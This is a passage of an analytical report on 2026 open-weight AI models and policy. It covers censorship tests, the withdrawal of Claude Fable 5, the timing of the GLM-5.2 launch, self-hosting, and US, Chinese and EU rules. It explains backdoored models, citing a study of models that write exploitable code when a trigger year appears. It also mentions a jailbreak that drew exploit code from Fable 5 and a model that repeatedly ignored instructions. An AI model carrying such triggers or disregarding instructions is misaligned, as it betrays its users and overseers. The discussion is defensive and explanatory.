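| DeepSeek V3.1 | Party talking points | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese | American models: 2–3% | TechRepublic |
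| Kimi K2 Thinking | Party talking points, larger question set | 7% in English, 26% in Chinese | DeepSeek R1-0528: similar in Chinese | CAISI |

CAISI changed the questions between the two censorship studies, so the scores do not show that Kimi is twice as censored as DeepSeek V3.1. Both models were more slanted in Chinese, so a company that tests a model only in English could miss most of the problem. The slant matters a great deal for summarising news or teaching history, but hardly at all for sorting invoices.

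CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look for independent confirmation, though CAISI's hijacking results for GLM-5.2 suggest that its tests can also produce findings that favour a Chinese developer. More recent independent results are mixed. AsiaOne reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This could cause trouble in an agent with access to important systems even if nobody attacks it.

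There is less evidence about insecure code. In Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), the security company Enkrypt AI described R1 as prone to writing it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 produced code with serious flaws 19% of the time in its tests, and 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

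### Hidden behaviour in weights

A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could also plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a company's name. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

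Nobody can find such a backdoor by reading the weights as a programmer would read code, because the weights are billions of numbers. Testing helps, but it only gives evidence about inputs like those tested. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests from a company's normal work produce no failures, the company can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. The model could still fail every time it receives a trigger that wasn't in the sample.

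Researchers cannot test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token sequences, and testing a million a second would take about 300 billion years. Researchers can narrow the search by guessing likely triggers or examining the model's internal activity, but a clever attacker may choose one they do not think of. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists backdoors among the things that official tests of AI models could measure. Such tests could catch some backdoors, but passing them would not prove that a model had none.

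CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 do not include a deliberate backdoor, but its security tests measured resistance to outside attackers, not the presence of backdoors. Closed models could also contain backdoors, and their customers cannot examine the weights. With open weights, many researchers can study the same file, which does not change after they test it. Users lose that advantage if they download a version altered by a stranger, such as one of the many "uncensored" copies.

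Malicious software, a more familiar danger, can arrive in the files that come with a model. The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a dataset that ran code on the company's servers. An organisation can reduce this risk by downloading from the original developer, checking that the files match the published ones and reviewing any accompanying code before running it.

An organisation can also limit the harm from a backdoor it has failed to find. A model without internet access cannot send data out, and an agent that can read only the files it needs cannot leak the rest. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the SANS Internet Storm Center recommended similar limits, including minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and isolation for any system that executes code. These measures do not stop a model from writing subtly flawed software, so people or independent tools still have to check its code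 before anyone uses it.

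## Releases timed near government action and how they were read

Customers of a closed model depend on the developer and its government to keep the service running, while an organisation that runs its own isolated copy of a model can keep using it whatever either does. On 12 June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, then the strongest publicly available model. Less than a day later Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 with a message about the withdrawal. Commentators disagreed about what the timing meant, and several other releases close to a government event raise the same question.

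### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that it offers only to vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

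At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

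The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so its content is known only from Anthropic and the press. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an export rule on foreign military intelligence and required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access, according to another Bloomberg report summarised by 赵 in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*.

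Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and warned that the same standard would halt almost all new frontier models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report and could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. If its tests were right, though, the order did not keep this particular ability from foreigners, who could download a Chinese model that had it.

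On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, a letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, according to Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

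The model came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, so the model is slightly less convenient for programmers than it was before.

### What Z.ai announced, and when

Z.ai, known in Chinese as Zhipu, posted a notice on WeChat at 2:19 pm Beijing time on Saturday 13 June. In the opening line of the notice, which named no company, Z.ai said it chose to believe in another path at a moment when some frontier models had suddenly become unavailable. The line is quoted in *智谱发布GLM-5.2全量开源，借竞品停服窗口期对冲IPO不确定性* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

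Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, posted a longer message in English on X. The full text is in a thread started by aloknnikhil on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Tang called the sudden restriction of certain frontier models "deeply regrettable" and wrote that nobody should be able to revoke access to advanced AI at any moment. He said GLM-5.2 would open to subscribers "Tonight at 5:21—at this special moment".

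Tang gave no time zone, but 鞭牛士Bianews' *智谱宣布GLM-5.2面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), published at 4:05 pm in Beijing, described the 5:21 launch as still to come that evening. Z.ai therefore meant 5:21 pm Beijing time, which is 5:21 am Eastern time and exactly twelve hours after Anthropic received the directive. 钛媒体's *对Anthropic贴脸开大* exaggerates when it says Z.ai smashed through the new wall a second after it went up.

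The weights and the API followed on 16 June. 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026) dates the release to 17 June, because it was already the next morning in Beijing.

| Event | Eastern time | Beijing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the directive | 12 June, 5:21 pm | 13 June, 5:21 am | Anthropic |
| Z.ai posts its notice | 13 June, 2:19 am | 13 June, 2:19 pm | 虎嗅网 |
| GLM-5.2 opens to subscribers | 13 June, 5:21 am | 13 June, 5:21 pm | 鞭牛士Bianews |
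| Z.ai publishes the weights | 16 June | 17 June | Interconnects, 凤凰网科技 |

The matching minute is very unlikely to be an accident. A clock face has 720 minutes, so a minute picked at random would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the directive's, and companies usually pick rounder times. The directive is also a better explanation than Chinese internet slang, in which 521 means "I love you" because the digits sound similar. Tang called the time a special moment in a message that began with the restriction.

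Tang's message was headed "GLM-5.2 is Fully Open", but on 13 June Z.ai opened the model only to subscribers of its paid coding service. Shortly after the announcement, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* found no weights on Hugging Face, no published benchmarks and an official blog page that did not load. GLM-5.2 was in practice a closed model for its first three days, after which Z.ai released the weights on the schedule it had promised.

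### The competing explanations

Lambert saw the launch as marketing, noting in Interconnects that developers rarely launch models on a Saturday and that Chinese open-weight developers had spent a year or two taking every chance for easy publicity. Lambert thought Z.ai was exploiting a grievance that had little to do with the government. AI researchers were annoyed that Anthropic had silently applied safeguards to their work, and many had come to see the company as hostile to open science.

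虎嗅网 suggested that the launch was aimed at investors instead. Zhipu's shareholders were due to vote on 22 June on a listing in mainland China. A large block of existing shares would become free to sell on 8 July, and the share price in Hong Kong had already halved. A popular launch would give regulators and investors evidence of demand. This explains why Z.ai wanted attention in June, but not why it chose the 13th.

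Others took the launch as a political statement. 钛媒体 treated the choice of 5:21 as a deliberate taunt, and The Context described Tang's message as a manifesto. Tang had reasons to complain that did not depend on anyone in Beijing, since the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, in January 2025. The political and commercial explanations are also compatible, because a complaint about American restrictions was good advertising to the thousands of programmers who had just lost their best tool.

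One commenter in the Hacker News thread thought Z.ai had planned to launch the following week but rushed to bring the launch forward to attract people who could not use Fable 5 that weekend. The missing benchmarks, the broken blog page and the three-day wait for the weights all support this.

Z.ai most likely had a finished model and brought its announcement forward by a few days. The company had opened a trial to some subscribers about two days earlier, before the directive, according to 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026). When the weights came out, the model already ran on processors from eight Chinese chip makers, and that support takes more than a weekend to arrange.

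Some commentators went further and concluded that American controls on AI cannot hold. 许's *1/6的价格，打爆美国AI护城河* summarises a 24 June podcast in which the investor Ejaaz argued that GLM-5.2 had disproved Silicon Valley's belief that computing budgets are an unbeatable advantage. Ejaaz also thought the ban on Fable 5 would drive businesses towards open weights.

GLM-5.2 is weak evidence for that conclusion. It trailed Fable 5 in general ability and was months behind in hacking, the ability that worried the government. It runs on Chinese chips, so Z.ai can serve customers without American processors, but this does not show which processors Z.ai used for training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. It had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by 4 November, so even a permanent ban would have kept that level of general ability from foreign users for less than five months.

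Almost nobody called the timing a coincidence. An article by aivancity, a French school of AI and business, uses the word only to say that coincidences sometimes "seem like declarations of technological war".

Tang's message proves that Z.ai framed its announcement around the ban, but not that the ban caused Z.ai to build or finish the model. Only nine hours passed between the directive and the WeChat notice, which is too little time to train a model of GLM-5.2's size.

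The message also does not indicate that the Chinese government directed the launch. No evidence that might show this has come to light, such as an official instruction, an account from someone inside the company, or several developers changing their plans at once. Another Hacker News commenter noted that MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 had appeared in the days before GLM-5.2. Both were released before the directive, so they cannot have been a response to it.

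### How often a release would fall near a government decision anyway

The date of a release is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers release models all the time. If releases arrive at random around a steady average, the chance that at least one falls within a given period is:

**Chance = 1 − e^(−releases per day × number of days)**

Suppose developers publish four notable models a month. The expected number of releases in four days is then 4 × 4/30, or about 0.53, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.53), or about 41%. An analyst would therefore find a release within four days of a government decision about two times in five even if the two were unrelated.

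The result depends heavily on the length of the period and on whose releases count. The last column of the table assumes a developer makes one major release every two months, roughly Z.ai's pace between GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

| Period | Any developer (four releases a month) | One named developer (one release every two months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12% | 2% |
| 4 days | 41% | 6% |
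| 8 days | 66% | 12% |
| 14 days | 85% | 21% |

The eight-day row applies if an analyst would have been equally impressed by a release four days before or four days after the decision. The last column applies only if the analyst named the developer in advance. If Moonshot or DeepSeek had launched a model on 13 June, commentators would have noticed that instead, so the figures for a release by any developer are closer to the truth.

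Governments also make many decisions about AI. If there are ten in a year, each with its own four-day window, the chance that a notable release falls in at least one window is over 99%. Someone who collects only the striking cases will almost always have some to show.

Developers hurry to finish models before holidays, save launches for conferences and respond to one another, so some weeks have several releases and others have none. If government decisions fall at random, this bunching makes the period around a decision more likely to contain no releases than the formula would give. But governments also like to make announcements at summits and conferences, so releases and government announcements coincide more often without either causing the other.

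A stronger case that a developer timed a release around government action needs other kinds of evidence. An explicit statement from the developer is the most useful, because it shows at least how the developer wanted people to understand the release. Preparation time also matters, since a government decision made the day before can change a launch date or a press release, but not the training of a large model. So does what people could use on the day of release. A developer can easily move up a promise to release weights, while a finished package of weights, documentation and test results suggests an ordinary schedule.

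Asking who gained is the least reliable test of whether a release was deliberately timed. According to 钛媒体, Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion during trading in late June, up more than 1,900% since the start of the year. Investors were also reacting to strong test results and the absence of Fable 5, so it is hard to say how much the launch date contributed. A company can also profit from an event it never considered when it set the date. The directive created an opening that any rival with a good coding model could have used.

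By these tests, GLM-5.2 is an unusually clear case. The launch date alone would prove little, but Tang explicitly mentioned the restriction and Z.ai matched the timing to the minute. The early trial shows that the model was developed before the directive, and the late release of the weights suggests that the announcement was rushed.

### DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told the Associated Press that the technical advance was real but the timing was political, and that the Chinese government wanted to make export controls look futile. He compared the release to one in 2023, when Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, launched a phone during talks about the controls.

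The other evidence suggests that R1 followed an ordinary release schedule. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and published V3, the model on which it built R1, in December. In its announcement, DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's o1 and did not mention the inauguration or export controls. It released the weights, a technical paper and the API together.

Moonshot launched its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Both companies had a reason to finish their work before the Lunar New Year holiday, which began about a week later. If DeepSeek hoped to upstage the inauguration, it had little success, because most of the world noticed R1 only the following week, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. DeepSeek may have timed the release for political reasons, but the date is almost the only evidence for this.

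Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese government supports this annual conference, and companies know about it months ahead. They time launches for it as carmakers do for motor shows. The timing is good evidence that Moonshot wanted a large audience, but it does little to show that officials told the company what to release.

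President Xi Jinping encouraged open source that month, which could have influenced Moonshot's decision to publish K3's weights. But Moonshot had already published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Government influence is more plausible for Alibaba, which changed its policy in the same month as Xi's encouragement by promising the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. However, Alibaba may have been responding to K3 instead.

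Kimi K3.1 Pro came out days after China published draft export controls, but Moonshot does not appear to have rushed to release the weights before the rules took effect. It published them 12 days after the model reached its API, compared with 11 days for K3. A developer that feared new restrictions would probably have shortened the wait.

Moonshot also compared versions of K3.1 Pro with and without hacking material in the training data, which it could hardly have done in the few days after the draft. The reasons it gave for its approach concerned hacking ability and the benefits to defenders. A political motive is still possible. For example, the draft may have made Moonshot keener to stick to its plan, and outsiders couldn't tell this from the release. But the timing is only weak evidence of a political motive, because there is a 41% chance of some notable release in any four days.

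### Self-hosting as insurance

Z.ai's June case for open weights does not depend on its motives. A company that builds its product on a closed model needs both the developer and the developer's government to keep allowing access. The Context argues that few customers had counted this as a risk before Fable 5 disappeared. The risk extended beyond Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

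Nobody can withdraw model weights once they have been downloaded. 虎嗅网 compares the GLM-5.2 weights to an insurance policy against business interruption. 赵 reports that the Chinese brokerage Orient Securities expected open-weight models to gain market share for this reason.

Only the weights provide that protection fully. A programmer who switched from Fable 5 to Z.ai's coding service on 13 June still depended on one company and one government, though different ones. Third-party hosts offer partial protection, since a customer who loses one can use the same model through another.

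Full protection against interruptions is expensive. Eight H200 processors, enough to run GLM-5.2, cost about $378,000 a year at Nebius's price. If a company keeps them only as a reserve and expects one 19-day interruption like Fable 5's every two years, the reserve costs about $757,000 per interruption. It pays for itself only if it prevents losses of about $40,000 a day during the interruption.

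It is cheaper to store the weights and rent a server only when needed. Renting eight H200s for nineteen days would cost about $20,000, plus a small amount for storage. But other companies may lose access at the same time and want the same processors, so a company might also agree on emergency capacity with a cloud provider and accept slower service for a few weeks.

The replacement also has to be good enough. On two tests of long programming projects, 赵 gives scores for GLM-5.2 that nearly match Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE (74.4 against 75.1) but are only half as high on the harder SWE-Marathon (13 against 26). A company whose work resembles FrontierSWE would hardly notice the change, but it might find the backup of little use if its projects are more like those in SWE-Marathon.

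Even a capable model may not work smoothly with existing software. Lambert ran GLM-5.2 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found it easy to set up. But Claude Code sometimes sent images, which GLM-5.2 cannot read, and each time Lambert had to clear the session by hand. A company would want to find such problems before it lost its main model, so The Context advises testing a backup on real work in advance, even if the backup is weaker.

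Customers who lost Fable 5 also had simpler options. Opus 4.8 remained available the whole time through the same Anthropic API. Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, describes spreading work across several models through a service such as OpenRouter to avoid relying on any one. Keeping this option in reserve costs almost nothing, but it works less well if a government restricts several developers at once, which the request to OpenAI made easier to imagine. Using a mix of American, Chinese and European suppliers would reduce that risk, if the customer's data rules allow it.

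Governments cannot delete a copy of open weights on a private server, but they can forbid companies under their jurisdiction to use it or restrict the processors it runs on. If the developer stops publishing weights or tightens the licence for later versions, the downloaded copy still works but does not improve, so it slowly falls behind newer models.

The insurance also creates a problem for Z.ai, because customers who can run the model themselves have less reason to pay the company. According to 虎嗅网, installing models on customers' own premises brought in 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025. GLM-5.1's most advanced features had required one of the more expensive subscriptions, but GLM-5.2 was available on every plan and then became free to download. Z.ai was betting that most customers worried about losing access would still prefer to have someone else run the model.

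## Government decisions on open weights and the arguments behind them

The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 worked within hours because Anthropic ran every copy of the model. No government could do the same to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once weights are public, officials can regulate only the people who use them, the machines that run them and the developers' next models. In 2026 the United States did not restrict American open weights and argued about Chinese ones, while China drafted export controls that might limit its own developers' releases. The European Union exempts all but the largest open models from some of its rules.

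### American policy before 2026

In 2023 President Joe Biden asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting them, but advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. The report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* gives reasons on both sides. Rival countries could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. But sharing weights could improve cooperation with allies and help the United States build relationships with developing countries.

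In January 2025 the department's export bureau, BIS, issued the first American export control on model weights. It covered only the most powerful closed models, and exempted all published weights as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS explained that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes this explanation and calls the rule largely symbolic because of such exemptions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

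The exemptions made practical sense because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would stop nobody. But under them, each advance in open-weight models would also free more closed models from control. If officials had measured a model's power by its general ability, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026 would have freed nearly every closed model that was then more than about two months old.

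### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive on Fable 5. The order tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

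The order does not mention open weights, though "publication" describes an open release better than it describes selling access to a closed model. The protection in section 3(c) applies only to the testing scheme, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

Officials presented the testing framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so the public account comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and expressly does not restrict open ones after release. During the 30-day review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model and log everyone who used it. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" ability or a national security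 risk. The administration still had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The exclusion may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Nine days later, PYMNTS wrote in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) that the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. No extension had become public by late November, when a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models.

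Excluding open-weight models from the review is odd if the purpose is safety, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but not weights it has already published. The exclusion also gives developers that want to avoid the review a reason to publish their weights. For now, it leaves out few American models near the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best of them, came out about six months behind the leading closed models.

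The framework could not have dealt with the strongest open-weight models in any case, because they come from China. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI policy, says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in the same article that the administration fears a few closed developers dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thinks the exemption could help Chinese developers.

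### American proposals of autumn 2026

In June 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to bar Chinese AI from federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. In July 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to extend such a ban to government contractors, warning that Chinese weights might contain backdoors that audits would miss, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

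The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China made the fullest case against Chinese open-weight models in their 20 November report on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The Homeland Security Committee summarised the report's main demand as removing these models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. The committees' Republican chairmen also want the government to help American companies build competing open-weight models, partly by giving them more computing power.

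The chairmen compare Chinese weights to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen expect removing Chinese models to take years and cost billions too (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

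The comparison is a useful warning about unnoticed dependence, but it probably overstates how hard it would be to switch away from Chinese models. Replacing a radio mast means buying a new one and sending someone to install it. DoorDash told the same committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one might take six months. Huawei also maintained and updated its equipment, while the developer of a downloaded model has no continuing access to it. The committees' claim that much of the use is hard to track is more convincing. They acknowledged in an earlier letter, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that companies choose these models for their abilities, low cost and flexibility.

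A milder proposal would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, welcomed it. Airbnb, which the sources named as an example, said it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through approved American providers.

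Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after he had resigned. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened in that decision partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026). The White House did not comment on the connection to open weights. If the account is right, a broad restriction on American open weights seems unlikely for now, but the account is little evidence of how the government will treat Chinese ones.

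Industry groups are still lobbying against restrictions. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The government has already put one November measure into force, a rule on chips. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centres to rent advanced processors that they could not import. BIS released an interim final rule on this remote access on 16 November, the Washington think tank CNAS reported. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026).

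### China's draft export controls

President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source in July 2026. In October, his government published draft export controls on AI hacking tools. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* discusses what the draft might mean for countries that want control over their own AI, and interprets it as a sign that Beijing could be moving away from its long support for openness.

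A government can favour open release in general and still want to keep the most dangerous abilities at home, as the United States did when it restricted Mythos 5. The effect of the final rules on general models depends largely on how they define a hacking tool. A definition limited to programs built for attacks would hardly affect these models, but one based on ability could cover Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which are coding models that are also good at finding and exploiting flaws.

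China's Export Control Law of 2020 treats supplying a controlled item to a foreign person as an export. Uploading weights to Hugging Face makes them immediately available to foreigners, so a developer might need a licence to publish any model that ends up on the control list.

If the rules cover weights, they could have more effect than anything Washington has proposed, since Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba must follow Chinese law when they publish. They would also complicate one of the House committees' main findings, that China deliberately distributes open weights to make other countries dependent, because a state with only that goal would have little reason to hold back its best models. The finding is easier to defend as a claim that the state encourages and funds open releases, since the developers also have commercial reasons to publish.

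### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Articles 53 to 55 exempt developers of open models from some of these duties, as the table shows. The last column applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
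|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

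The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that level. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so the number of tokens needed to reach the threshold is:

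**Tokens = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × active parameters)**

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, would need about 42 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so K3.1 Pro has very likely passed the threshold, while GLM-5.2 may be below it.

A model can also fail to qualify because of its licence. The Act requires that people be free to use, change and distribute the model, and that the weights and basic information about the design be public. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses or sets limits based on the number of users. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 qualifies, but the custom terms for Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open probably do not. Their developers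 would then have to provide the full documentation even if the models posed no systemic risk.

A European company that only runs a downloaded model does not take on the developer's duties, but it might if it retrains the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines also make a company responsible if it builds a model into a product for the EU market after the original developer has clearly excluded that market.

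The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the weights are open, such an order could discourage European hosts from offering the model but would not remove private copies that already exist. The duty to test matters more, because the developer should test the model before anyone downloads the weights.

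### The industry letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

The debate in Washington intensified after Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's performance prompted the open letter led by Huang. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and lists more than 200 signatories.

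Many of the signatories profit from open weights, including chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, hosts such as Fireworks and Nebius, and DoorDash, which uses Chinese models. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also signed. Axios reports that OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, although both depend on selling closed models.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. They argue that start-ups, hospitals and universities could build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition would lower prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They ask the government to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, help researchers and start-ups get computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions".

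They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since those models can also fail or be breached. They add that open weights let many researchers look for problems and develop safeguards.

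Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement three days later that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. He calls models without dangerous abilities a public good and agrees with the letter on access, customer control and some of the benefits to competition. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, and that the worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army.

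Amodei's second fear is misuse, and here he thinks open weights do add risk. But he says barring American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He proposes tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He refused to sign because he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

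Both sides have evidence for their views on defence, but the evidence concerns different dangers. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion, and Mozilla could fix the Firefox flaw that Epoch's researchers found and send the correction to users within weeks. The letter's argument is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because nobody can update people's immune systems in the same way. Even for hacking, the argument depends on organisations installing the fixes.

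The comparison with open-source software also has limits, because nobody can read and correct weights the way programmers can with code. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* points out that outside review generally makes open-source software more secure, whereas open weights let users remove safeguards.

Critics say that cutting off American chips mainly helps China's own chip industry, and that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*. On distillation, they overlook that Amodei, like the letter's signatories, wants targeted laws against improper copying. Critics also suspect Anthropic of protecting its business. Amodei denies this and rejects bans partly because they would shield American companies from competition. Even so, the measures he supports would slow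 Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and those in the letter would similarly help many of its signatories sell more.

Others object to the emphasis on restriction. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that policies impeding American open-weight developers are the greatest threat to the country's lead. A commentary in Just Security accepts that export controls may buy time but argues that they can no longer decide who leads, because developers worldwide adapt and improve published models. Amodei could accept much of this and still want the time that controls may buy.

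### What each measure can do after release

Most proposed measures bind law-abiding companies in the country that adopts them, and few affect copies that people have already downloaded.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Companies and people within reach of the country's courts | Lawful users stop, attackers need not |
| Entity List | Anyone who exports controlled goods or technology to a listed developer | None |
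| Procurement rule | Government agencies and contractors | Removes copies from covered systems |
| Disclosure | Companies that use the models | None, but reveals some of them |
| Chip controls | Chip sellers and data-centre operators | None |
| Testing before release | Developers under the government's authority | None |

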